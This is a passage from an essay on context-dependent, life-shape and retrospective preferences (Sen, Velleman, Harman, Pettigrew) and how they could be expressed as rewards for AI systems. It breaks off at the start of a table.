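Votes on pairs cannot show how adding a third answer changes people's or models' choices, so Bakshi and colleagues gave language models acting as judges menus of three. When they pooled the choices over all the questions, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it copied. Within single questions the shift was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI system that selects from a list, and also found that an added option drew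 probability away from the option it resembled, the reverse of the attraction effect. Both studies tested AI systems, so they leave open how often attraction and compromise effects distort the choices of the people who supply feedback.

### Which menu effects deserve respect

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a choice can reasonably depend on the menu. A polite guest who wants an apple takes one if there are two in the bowl, but leaves the last one. In another of his examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both choices violate independence, but neither is a mistake, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and the man learns something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

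A modeller could restore independence by describing the options more fully, as "the last apple" or "tea with someone who keeps cocaine". But if every change in the menu creates new options, no choice could violate independence. The fuller description is justified only if the chooser can say why the difference matters to her. The guest can point to politeness, but a walker who chose the ridge hut because of the annex probably wouldn't mention the annex.

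She might still have learned something from it. If she isn't sure what a good view normally costs, a similar room at £45 makes £40 look fair. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which a clearly worse option provides information that favours the better one. This would explain why a decoy can work even when people can see it but can't choose it. The information is useful if prices reflect quality, but not if the owner added the annex only to make the ridge hut look cheap. An experimenter could tell walkers how the owner had set the price and ask them to choose again. Those who had used the price as information should change their minds.

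Whether to remove the effects of context from AI feedback depends mainly on whether that context will still be present when the system acts. An annotator may favor a chatbot's answer because it appears beside a poor one, but a user usually sees only one answer. The effect of the poor answer is little guide to what the user will value, so a developer has good reason to remove it, for instance by showing the same answer beside several different alternatives. By contrast, if someone leaves the last apple out of politeness, that politeness still matters when a household robot passes round the bowl. A robot that had learned only "she likes apples" would serve her badly.

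This judgement is still needed with more flexible choice models. *DeepHalo* (2026) presents a neural network that lets the value of each option depend on the whole set of options. In its simplest setting, without information about the options' features, it can approximate any pattern of context-dependent choice. Such a network could learn that the annex makes the ridge hut more likely to be chosen and that the last apple stays in the bowl. But it would fit both patterns equally well, and choices alone would not show which of them the chooser would stand by.

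## The order of events in a life

Habit and context change a moment's worth by changing how it feels or what the person knows. Some philosophers think that the order of events matters even when no moment feels any different. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Every good or bad stretch of one life has an equal in the other, so the sums of momentary welfare are the same. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better for the person who lives it.

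*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has five twenty-year stretches at welfare levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other has the same levels in reverse. Both add up to 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and anyone who judges lives by the sum would have to call it the better life.

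### Velleman's argument

Velleman thinks he can challenge an additive theory without insisting that the improving life is better. It is enough, in his view, that people can reasonably entertain that judgement, because the theory rules it out in advance. But people can reasonably entertain a judgement that is false, so his argument depends heavily on his further premises and examples.

One premise is that a person's welfare at a moment depends only on the facts of that moment, whether or not she is aware of them. Nobody says that a man who dies at the height of his career fared worse and worse towards the end because he kept acquiring ambitions that death would frustrate. Similarly, success at fifty may make up for a hard youth, but it doesn't make that youth any less hard.

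The other premise is that the value of a longer period depends on how its events are connected. Velleman supports this with several cases, beginning with an argument he borrows from the philosopher Connie Rosati. If welfare were additive, every happy year of childhood would permanently raise the lowest total that a life could reach. But people who read about a happy childhood in a biography do not think that its subject is already fifteen years ahead. An additive theorist can reply that perhaps they should think so, since no later disaster can take those years away.

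Learning from misfortune is a harder case to answer. Suppose a woman falls seriously ill and learns something important from it. If lessons simply added value, an equally valuable lesson from an encyclopedia would do just as well, but most people think it matters that she learned from the illness. The illness can't gain extra value as a means to the lesson, because if means had value on top of their ends, everyone would have a reason to reach every goal by the longest route. Velleman concludes that the lesson changes the illness's meaning, or its place in the story of her life. The illness was still as bad for her at the time, but it is no longer a complete loss.

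He also compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by contentment. One divorces and remarries happily, while the other's marriage matures into a happy one. Velleman thinks the second life may be better even if the days are equally good. To rule out the obvious explanation, that the second person got what she wanted, he supposes that both had also wished, just as strongly, to start afresh with somebody else. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which years of effort make the marriage happy.

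If both premises are true, two lives can have the same welfare at every moment and still differ in value as wholes. Velleman also denies that a person's welfare at a moment is a share of the value of her whole life. He argues that she lives through each moment as the present, and that what is good for her from that viewpoint really is good for her. He concludes that she has two sets of interests, in doing well now and in having a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other.

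### Timing, direction and connections

Michael Slote had earlier compared two politicians. One reaches high office after years in the wilderness and dies while still in power, and the other holds the same office when young, loses it and never gets it back. Slote thinks the first is more fortunate because people give more weight to what happens late in life. He also gives the prime of life more weight than childhood or old age. Either way, the value of a life is a weighted sum:

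V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the weights rise evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, Temkin's improving life scores 270 and his declining life 230. A theory with these weights is still additive, because Debreu's theorem allows a different function for each period. It gives up only temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of a good makes no difference in itself. It also implies that enough happiness in childhood can make up for any later disaster. If a childhood year counts half as much as a year of middle age, two extra units at age ten offset the loss of one at fifty. Velleman disagrees, because he thinks no amount of earlier happiness can offset certain turns in a life.

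Joshua Glasgow, whom Dorsey quotes, thinks direction matters: it is bad in itself to be worse off than before, and good in itself to be better off. In the simplest version of this idea, every rise adds a fraction κ of its size and every fall subtracts the same fraction. The steps in between cancel, which leaves

V = Σuₜ + κ(uₙ − u₁)

If κ is one half, Temkin's lives score 290 and 210. But this score is also a weighted sum, in which the first stretch has a weight of one half and the last has a weight of one and a half. A concern for direction is non-additive only if it takes another form, such as counting falls more than rises.

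Suppose a woman scores a life by summing her welfare in each period, then adding half of each rise and subtracting the whole of each fall. She prefers (20, 40, 60) to (40, 32, 60), by 140 to 138. If the final period is 0 in both lives instead of 60, she prefers the one that starts at 40, by 32 to 30. Her preference reverses when the only change is to a period that is the same in both lives, so her preferences are non-additive.

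Velleman's own explanation relies on the connections between events in a life. A politician's years of struggle might end in an election victory or in a lottery win that lets him retire. Even if his welfare at each moment is the same in both lives, the victory rewards his struggle, while the lottery win makes it irrelevant. A formula that uses only levels of welfare and their order gives both lives the same value.

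The three explanations agree about the original example but disagree about other pairs:

| Pair of lives with equal sums | Later years weigh more | Direction matters | Connections matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good years in the thirties or in the fifties, with level years before and after | Fifties better | Equal | Equal |
| A lifetime of bare pleasure from a machine, steadily rising or steadily falling | Rising better | Rising better | Equal |
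| Struggle that ends in election or in a lottery win, with the same welfare at every moment | Equal | Equal | Election better |

Velleman suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would not care which decade was the good one. Dorsey considers the machine and sees no difference between the two lives. He also sees no difference between a weekend that starts with a party and ends with a hangover and one with the order reversed. He compares a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies with an American football player whose career peaked at 33. Both had excellent careers, and Dorsey sees no reason to prefer the later peak.

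These verdicts support the view that connections between events matter, but they are one philosopher's intuitions. Glasgow accepts that the improving weekend is better. The election and lottery cases are the most useful pair, because neither timing nor direction can explain a preference between them.

Those who accept that connections between events matter disagree about which ones do. Dorsey emphasises success in long-term projects. Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, argues that a pauper who becomes a king has the better life because it shows growth, and that redemption has no value of its own. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to quantify how much a good life story benefits the person who lives it.

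### Hidden pleasures and good stories

An additive theorist can reply that people comparing the two lives do not really hold the sums equal. Someone whose life is improving usually feels hope and later pride, while someone in decline often feels regret. If the improving life contains 5 extra points of pleasure from these feelings in each stretch, its total is 275 and the sum explains the preference. Fred Feldman, who defends an additive theory based on pleasure and pain, has developed explanations of this kind.

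Dorsey answers with an example that excludes these feelings. He imagines a fallen celebrity who hates being in prison but doesn't mind having once been better off, and Dorsey still thinks this life lacks something that the same life in reverse order would have. But readers may keep assuming that the celebrity minds the fall, because almost everyone they know would. An experimenter could describe people who lose all their memories at forty and ask whether a life that improves still seems better. If the preference for improvement shrank, feelings about the past would probably explain part of that preference.

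The election case has the same difficulty. Winning an election after years of work normally feels better than winning the lottery, so a reader may find it hard to treat the two as equal.

People may also be judging how good a story a life makes instead of how good the life is for the person. Velleman replies that he means the story of a better life, not a life that makes a better story. Fletcher, in *All's Well*, adds that a decline can make just as good a story, as the popularity of tragedy shows. He also cites Rosati's remark that no one would rationally want many of the lives that make excellent stories. People can evidently tell a good story from a good life. They may still judge a life more kindly because they like a happy ending, and these replies do not rule out that narrower worry.

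A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends the additive view. It argues that narrative matters to how well a life goes only when it affects the person's experience, and that no period of life inherently counts for less than another. On this view, the lesson the woman learned from an illness would matter only through its effect on what she later felt.

Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, proposes that a life's shape has value for people who want that shape and may be bad for people who don't. Dorsey objects that a woman who rose from prison to fame might never have wanted an improving life as such, only to succeed as a coach, and that the turnaround would still make her life better. But Bruckner's view avoids imposing a philosopher's preferred shape on someone who would rather have her best years early.

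### Counting connections inside the moments

Dorsey accepts that connections matter but thinks an additive theory can accommodate them. In his example, winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college players of American football, is better for an athlete who trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and happens to be given it. Dorsey says the athlete is better off at that moment, because a moment's welfare can depend on events at other times. The value of a life could then be the sum of the values of its moments. Hersch and Weltman (2022) also defend an additive approach in *A New Well-Being Atomism*. On their view, the value of a life depends solely on the value of each of its moments.

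Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that the trophy example shows only how the past can affect the present. To keep lifetime well-being equal to the sum of well-being at each moment, Dorsey also needs the future to affect the past. Suppose the triumph makes the athlete arrogant, and they lose all their friends a year later as a result. They might then have been much less well off while receiving the trophy than anyone could have known at the time. Brown finds this implausible because it would mean nobody could tell how well a person was doing until that person's life was over.

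Brown also argues that the proposal undermines the example it is meant to explain. If good connections raise momentary welfare, the improving life has the larger sum, and it is no longer puzzling that it is better. If the stated levels already include the connections, the sums are equal, and the lives are equally good on an additive theory. A defender can say that the levels were equal only before the connections were counted. Brown grants this but points out that the example then assumes Dorsey's theory and can't be evidence for it.

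This dispute matters less than it seems, because Dorsey concedes that his theory and Velleman's can rank all lives in the same order. In both theories, the value of winning a trophy depends on what happens in other years, so the preferences are not separable over time. Nobody can calculate Dorsey's sum correctly until they have seen the whole life, and a system that scored each year only on that year's events would make mistakes under either theory.

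### Do moments have a welfare to add?

In *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, King distinguishes how a person is faring at a given time from how good her life is on the whole. Ben Bramble thinks that only welfare over a whole life matters in its own right. An attraction of this view is that it avoids an old puzzle about death. Death seems bad for the person who dies, but it is hard to say when she is worse off, because she is not yet dead beforehand and has no welfare afterwards. If only welfare over a whole life matters, we don't need to identify such a time.

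An obvious difficulty for Bramble is that a person in agony wants the pain to stop now and need not be thinking about her life as a whole. Bramble can say that the pain makes her life worse. But he then has to explain how much worse two hours of pain would make it than one, which again raises the question of whether welfare adds up over time.

Velleman assumes that some animals, such as cows, can't think of themselves as lasting through time and so can't care about sequences of good and bad moments. He concludes that these moments have no combined value for the animal, and that an early death does not harm it. This is hard to accept about pain. A farmer who can spare a cow nine of ten painful hours seems to have a strong reason to do so for the cow's sake. On Velleman's view, though, ten hours of pain are no worse for the cow than one, even though each hour is bad for it when it comes.

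Michal Masny has recently challenged a different assumption, that how good a life is depends only on what happens in it. Masny thinks it also depends on what could have happened but didn't. If Masny is right, even a complete record of a person's moments and the connections between them would leave out something that affects how good their life is. Fletcher (2024) replies to this theory in *Not Living My Best Life*.

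### Bad beginnings and good endings

A life can also improve over time because its beginning was worse. In *All's Well*, Fletcher imagines a parent who moves to a duller town to make a child's early years a little less happy, so that the child's life will slope upwards. The parent seems to have no reason at all to do this. Glasgow answers that the value of the slope is always smaller than the difference in welfare between the first and last moments, so the sacrifice never makes the life better overall. Fletcher finds this limit on the slope's value suspiciously convenient.

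The simple formula for direction makes it look less so. Lowering happiness in the first period by 1 subtracts 1 from total happiness and adds κ for direction. This makes the life worse whenever κ is below 1, which means whenever happiness in the first period still adds to the value of the life. The parent gains a little slope but gives up more happiness than the slope is worth.

Fletcher prefers to say that the end of a life carries extra weight. In one of his cases, a vet gives dogs a painful vaccination in mid-life and a painless death, while another gives a painless vaccination and a painful death. The amount of pain is the same, and the dogs immediately forget the vaccination, but an owner has some reason to choose the painless death. His view avoids the problem of the duller town, because making the beginning of a life worse does not improve its end. But it can't explain a preference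 for the election over the lottery, because those two lives can end equally well.

Extra weight on endings also means adding pleasant time to a life can make it worse. Suppose the last year of a life counts five times as much as any other year. Thirty years at level 10 are worth 290 + 50 = 340, but adding one more year at level 1 lowers the total to 300 + 5 = 305. Fletcher, who thinks the period with extra weight may be as short as the last few hours, accepts this kind of result and points to people who would rather die than go on into a decline that is still mildly pleasant. Velleman also thinks a person may rationally be willing to die with some good weeks still ahead if an earlier death would make a better end to her life story.

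### The James Dean experiments

In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found that participants thought more highly of a wonderful life if it stopped suddenly than if some mildly pleasant years followed. They named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable with additional, moderately bad years than without them, which the researchers named after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Throughout, they found duration neglect, meaning that the length of a life had little effect on its rating.

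In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes a study in which participants read a short biography of an invented woman called Jen, who died suddenly and painlessly. They rated how desirable her life was and how much total happiness it contained. Doubling the length of a very happy life, from 30 years to 60, changed neither rating. Adding five years that were only slightly happy lowered the ratings of total happiness, even when the same people judged both versions one after the other.

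These results conflict with a simple sum, but they do not test Velleman's claim, because the lives did not have equal totals. If Jen has 30 years at level 9 and then 5 at level 5, the extra years raise her total from 270 to 295 but lower her average from 9 to about 8.4. People would prefer the shorter life if they averaged, gave extra weight to endings or disliked decline, and the studies can't show which of these explains their preference.

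At least some participants seem to have made a mistake in rating total happiness, because adding pleasant years cannot lower a total, whatever a person thinks about stories or endings. Averaging would explain both this error and the indifference to 30 extra happy years, which neither Velleman nor Slote would defend. If people also average when they judge improving and declining lives, those judgements are weaker evidence about welfare than they seem. But averaging can't fully explain Velleman's example, because his two lives have equal averages if they are equally long.

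A closer test would give participants two lives of equal length, show them the level of welfare in each year, and vary only whether success followed from earlier effort. It would also ask what participants wanted for themselves, because someone who rates Jen's longer life as worse might still accept five extra, mildly pleasant years if a doctor offered them.

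## Retrospective preferences: judging a choice by what one later wants

A retrospective preference is what a person later wishes had happened or wishes she had chosen. Two years after her trip, the walker wishes she had spent the money on cello lessons. Learning from her hindsight requires knowing why she changed her mind, because the same wish can have different causes.

She may have learned that an excellent teacher was offering cheap lessons that year. She may have forgotten how much she enjoyed the clear day and remember mainly the bus ride at the end, as the peak–end findings suggest. Or she may remember the trip accurately but now care less about hills and more about music. New information gives her later judgement more authority than the earlier one, and a faulty memory gives it less. A change of values doesn't obviously favour either judgement.

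A person who learns more after making a choice may wish she had chosen differently, even if she chose well given what she knew. Suppose carrying a heavy raincoat lowers a walker's comfort by 1 point, getting soaked without it lowers her comfort by 6, and the chance of rain is one half. Leaving the coat at home lowers her comfort by 3 points on average, so she should take it. If the day stays dry, she will still wish she had left it behind. A system that treated every such wish as evidence of a mistake would stop packing the coat after a dry week.

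### Updates and changes

After what Russell calls a preference update, a person knows her own tastes better, so her later judgement deserves more weight. A preference change brings no such knowledge, and Russell finds it hard to see why anyone would choose to undergo one. If a woman prefers A to B and knows that an experience will reverse her preference, having that experience will lead her to choose B, which she doesn't want now.

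Russell's example of someone guarding against such a change is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, mythical beings whose singing lured sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. Russell thinks Ulysses obviously wanted the crew to respect his initial preferences rather than those he would have under the spell.

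Ulysses is an unusually easy case because his new preference comes from a spell, would soon kill him if he acted on it, and will pass once the ship has left the island. A seriously ill patient who changes her mind about treatment may be thinking clearly, and she may hold her new view for the rest of her life. The story of Ulysses gives no reason to hold her to what she wanted when she was well.

It can also be hard to tell whether a person has learned something or her preferences have simply changed. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a woman who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that the book no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. If some literary standards are better than others, writing the novel has taught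 her something about it, and her later verdict deserves more weight. If they are only tastes, then her tastes have changed. Observing her wouldn't settle which description is correct, because that depends on whether literary standards can be right or wrong.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by imagining how they will look back on a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, so she concludes that she should work. This seems like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old girl considering having a baby could reason the same way. If she has one now, she will love the child and be glad she did. Harman thinks it is clear that the girl should wait until she is older, when she will be better prepared to be a mother and a child will do less harm to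 her education.

Harman argues that the girl's later gladness can be reasonable, rather than a mistake caused by an attachment that clouds her judgement. A mother can recognise that waiting would have made things much better overall and still reasonably prefer the world in which her own child exists. Her information and judgement may be as good as ever, but she now loves her child. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will later make her preference reasonable.

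The argument from gladness therefore needs a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which she rejects. The principle says that if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference in the future, and expects to be at least as well placed then to know and evaluate things, they should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. A belief is correct only if it is true, and the truth about a given question stays the same, so a better-informed future self is like an expert one can consult today. Preferences have no such fixed standard, because people form new attachments.

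A simpler objection is that if the girl waits, she will love a different child and be glad that she waited, so the argument supports both choices. Harman accepts that this shows something is wrong with the argument, but not what. Being glad either way doesn't seem to make both choices reasonable, because having the baby at fourteen still looks unreasonable. Nor can the girl just choose whatever will make her gladder. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child, but only mildly glad, as people are when they have been sensible, if she doesn't.

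Harman's most controversial example concerns the parents of a deaf baby who could have a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child hear speech. If they decline it, they will probably come to love a deaf adult whose friendships and character owe a great deal to deafness, and they won't wish for somebody different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes that deafness takes away more than it gives. Many deaf people reject that premise, and Pettigrew disagrees with her reading of the disability rights literature. But even without that premise, part of her argument holds, because the parents would be glad they had declined the implant whether or not deafness made their child's life worse, so their gladness can't show whether it did.

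She doesn't want people to stop using this kind of reasoning altogether. She will be glad she worked on the paper because working on it is better for her, so her future gladness is good evidence about what to do. Future gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

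Pettigrew's criticism is more radical. He thinks the reasoning always makes the wrong comparison, and he illustrates this with two pills. One makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, say at 7 and 9 points. The other makes her hate both, at −8 for the sorbet and −6 for the chocolate. The cafeteria serves the first pill with sorbet and the second with chocolate. Whichever menu she orders, she will prefer chocolate to sorbet, but she should obviously order the first, because she will value her dessert at 7 instead of −6. She should compare how much she will value each dessert if she gets it, regardless of whether she will then prefer the other one.

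In ordinary cases, though, the two comparisons usually give the same answer. An evening's work on a paper probably won't change what Harman thinks of films, so she will judge the choice by much the same standards whichever option she chose. Pettigrew's conclusion that the reasoning is "always deeply mistaken" therefore seems too strong as a warning against using gladness as evidence. Gladness is a poor guide when the choice changes the person who will later judge it, as having a child does.

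### Attachments and past pain

In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his 2013 book, Wallace (2016) explains why people find some decisions impossible to regret. He defines regret as an overall preference that things had gone differently, which commits a person to changing the past if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference. Someone who affirms the existence of her child is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that existence, including her own decision to conceive. But Wallace denies that affirming a decision justifies it after the fact. He takes the same view of the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family and later can't regret it.

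These commitments extend beyond a person's own choices. Suppose a woman's grandparents met as refugees from a war. Neither she nor her daughter would exist without the war, so her love for her daughter commits her to preferring a history that includes the war. Wallace thinks that, for all we know, people's attachments commit them to affirming atrocities. He calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

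The woman could reply that refusing to give up her daughter doesn't mean thinking the war was worth it. That seems right, but then what she would undo is a poor guide to what she thinks was good. A system that inferred the value of past events from what people would undo would conclude that everyone who had a child because of the war viewed it favourably.

A retrospective preference can also differ from an earlier one because time has passed. Harman discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she prefers the Sunday operation. On Sunday morning she wakes up unable to remember whether she has had an operation, and she hopes she had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over.

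Say the operations involve 10 and 6 units of pain. On Thursday she compares 10 with 6, but on Sunday she compares 0 with 6, because the 10 units would already be in the past. The comparison changes because she cares less about pain once it is over, not because she has learned anything new about how much either operation hurts or stopped minding pain. The total over her life is lower with the Sunday operation, whichever day she adds it up.

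Parfit thought people would be better off without this bias towards the future. Some philosophers also call it irrational, arguing that if the patient learns nothing between Thursday and Sunday, a preference that is reasonable on Sunday must have been reasonable on Thursday. Harman rejects this inference for the same reason she rejects the girl's argument. Even if the patient's hope on Sunday is reasonable, it does not help decide which operation to book. An assistant that chose on Thursday according to what the patient would prefer on Sunday morning would book the more painful operation.

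### Which self should count?

Pettigrew writes that he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that adopting would leave him less time for his friends, and he disliked the thought. But he had seen some of his friends become parents and start to value time with their child more than time with friends. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for the two possible futures of a woman facing the same decision.

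| When she judges | Life as a parent | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 6 |
| Later, if she adopts | 9 | 2 |
| Later, if she does not | 4 | 6 |

If only her present preferences count, she shouldn't adopt, because 6 is more than 4. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends this kind of view, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it serves one of her current desires. The view allows for prudence, because people generally care now about what happens to them later. If the woman wants her future self to be happy whatever that self values, she may already have reason to score parenthood higher than 4.

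Problems arise when a person doesn't care now about what will matter later. Pettigrew imagines a man whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety, in return for an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety. If he goes only by his present taste for excitement, he will pay. Parfit argued that theories based on present desires can't explain why future reasons have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right, but accepts that future reasons sometimes have this authority.

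Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* is close to the present-preference view. Machines would learn and carry out the current preferences of current people, and would follow them as they changed. This works well for a machine that makes tomorrow's breakfast but is less helpful for one that advises the woman on adoption, because the advice affects which preferences she will later have.

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a kind of corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. She should give each possible future a weighted average of the values that her selves in that future place on it. Leaving out her past selves and any uncertainty, that gives

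V = α × (value to her now) + (1 − α) × (value to her later)

where α is the weight of her present self. Not adopting is worth 6 whatever α is. Adopting is worth 4α + 9(1 − α), which comes to 6.5 if both selves count equally. She should therefore adopt as long as α is below 0.6. The 2 that she would give to childlessness once she was a parent never enters the calculation, although it is what makes her so glad that she adopted.

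The weights can change the answer. Pettigrew suggests that they depend partly on how closely two selves are connected, for example by memories, beliefs and values. They may also depend on whether one self has benefited from another's sacrifices. If the woman thinks that parenthood would change her so much that her later self deserves only 30 per cent of the weight, the value of adopting falls to 5.5 and she shouldn't adopt. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another, which some philosophers deny.

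The weighted average gives a plausible answer in a case close to Harman's. Pettigrew describes a woman with a virus who can conceive now or wait three months until it has gone. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She would love either child equally, so her later selves would give both futures the same score. But her present self strongly prefers to wait, so the weighted average favors waiting.

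A more cautious rule would act only on preferences that all of a person's selves share. The woman who might adopt prefers childlessness now but would prefer parenthood as a parent, so the rule doesn't settle whether she should adopt. It could still settle smaller questions. For example, if she adopts, she should save some money first if both selves would prefer that. A more decisive version of the rule would judge each future only by the selves in it. Both selves in the childless future prefer it, rating childlessness 6 and parenthood 4, while her present self objects to the future in which she adopts. But this version lets her present self veto any change she doesn't already welcome, however happy she would be afterwards.

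Agreement is even less help in an example from Krister Bykvist, whose article *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) Pettigrew considers the closest to his own project. A person must choose whether to marry, knowing that they will come to prefer whichever option they reject, so neither choice would have their later self's approval. Suppose they are indifferent now. Once married, they would give marriage 7 and single life 8. If they stayed single, they would give single life 3 and marriage 5. Under Pettigrew's rule they should marry, because 7 is more than 3, and accept that they will sometimes envy their single friends.

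The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that the woman can fill in the table. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. If becoming a parent is one of them, the woman can't know what it would be like for her, so she has no basis for writing 9 or 4. Paul suggests that she could decide instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. She might value the discovery at 7, against 6 for the life she already knows, and adopt for that reason.

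Pettigrew instead treats the missing number as uncertain. Suppose the woman will come to value parenthood at either 9 or 1. If her two selves have equal weight, adopting is better only if the chance of a 9 is above seven eighths. She could estimate that chance by asking parents who resemble her. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's experiences would not be authentic, because it wouldn't come from the woman's own understanding of the life she is choosing. But if she learned that half of all parents like her were miserable, she would be foolish to ignore it, however curious she was. Paul's argument is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of a 9, but she can still estimate how likely it is.

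### Contentment after deprivation

Later satisfaction is hardest to trust when people have adapted to having very little. Suppose a family takes a girl out of school at eleven. At forty she rates her life 8 out of 10 and doesn't wish it had gone differently. If she had stayed in school, she would have expected more from her life and rated it 7. Her higher rating doesn't mean that leaving school was good for her. Russell points out that culture and propaganda shape what people want so that they go along with existing power structures, which may partly explain her contentment.

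If she wanted to stay at school when she was eleven, her selves at least disagree. Suppose the girl gave staying 7 and leaving 2, and the woman gives them 7 and 8. With equal weights for the girl and the woman, staying is worth 7 and leaving 5. But she will be an adult for much longer than she was a child. If her adult selves together get 90 per cent of the weight, leaving rises to 7.4, while staying remains at 7. Pettigrew can resist this by giving less weight to later selves whose values have moved far from the girl's.

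This defence fails if she never wanted school. A girl who grows up being told that education is for her brothers may rate leaving 8 and staying 3, even at eleven. If she left, she would be satisfied both before and after, so leaving ranks higher whether we count only her present preferences, a weighted average, or only the preferences her selves share. All these rules rely on her own valuations, all of which the deprivation has shaped. Paul's argument at least explains why we can learn so little from her rejection of school, since she doesn't know what an education would have been like for her.

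But it would also be a mistake to dismiss what people say whenever they are content with a life others wouldn't choose. Harman mentions a paper by the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticises the view that deaf people's preference for their own lives is sour grapes, rating a worse option as better because they can't escape it. Harman agrees that the preference isn't misguided and denies only that it shows deafness is as good as hearing.

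The same distinction helps with the woman who left school. She may be right not to wish away a life that includes her husband, children and friends, but that is no reason to take her daughter out of school. What she wants for her daughter may be better evidence about leaving school than what she says about her own past, because her attachments to the people in her own life influence the answer less. If she would send the girl to school, her contentment probably never meant that she thought leaving was the better choice.

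If she wouldn't, someone could give her more information, or a chance to try what she missed. If her preference rests on a false belief, such as that girls can't learn mathematics, it should disappear once she sees that they can, which would be a preference update. But a year of evening classes might also change what she values, and then her new opinion wouldn't automatically override the old one.

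Russell suggests that machines could learn which ways of changing their preferences people find acceptable. Many people think they would end up with better preferences after travelling widely, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone in thought, but few think the same of being hit on the head. He calls an acceptable process "preference-neutral" if people don't expect it to push their preferences in any particular direction, though he admits that some will strongly disagree with the label. The woman's upbringing may have taught her that travel and argument corrupt people. A machine would then have to either respect this view and leave her adapted preferences in place, or override it and impose someone else's idea of a good education.

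If the eleven-year-old stays at school, she can still choose village life at twenty, but if she leaves, many other lives will be closed to her. This gives her guardian a reason to keep her in school that doesn't depend on predicting which life she will be gladder to have had. Relatedly, Russell reports that in assistance games, a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take actions that widen what that person can do. Keeping options open isn't always best, since it can be expensive and some people are happier with fewer choices.

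## Expressing history-dependent preferences as rewards

To act on the preferences described so far, a reinforcement-learning system needs a reward function that expresses them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that a system receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences it is true of.

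### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences among histories and among gambles over histories. Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. She can compare any two gambles (completeness), and her preferences are transitive. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). These four axioms guarantee that every history has a utility u, but not that u is a sum of rewards.

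The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, turns u into a sum. When the same step t comes before two histories, the difference in utility between them must be γ(t) times what it was without that step. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, and it may depend on the step but not on what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r gives

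u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

If γ can also be greater than 1, the fifth axiom reduces to the simpler condition that adding the same first step to two histories never changes which one is better.

This formula is more flexible than an ordinary discounted return because the discount can depend on what happens. A nap might be worth 1 in itself but leave a woman groggy, which halves the value of everything afterwards, while an hour's reading is worth 0 and has no after-effects. If her evening is worth 4, reading gives the higher total, 4 compared with 3. If it is worth 1, napping does, with 1.5 compared with 1. Her preference between napping and reading depends on a later event that both plans share, so it isn't separable over time, but a Markov reward can still express it.

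In another respect, the fifth axiom is stricter than separability. The person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 31 days to one in 30 days, has additive preferences. She still breaks the axiom, because adding the same 30 days without apples before both options reverses her choice.

The table applies the axioms to preferences from the earlier sections.

| Preference | Example | What fails |
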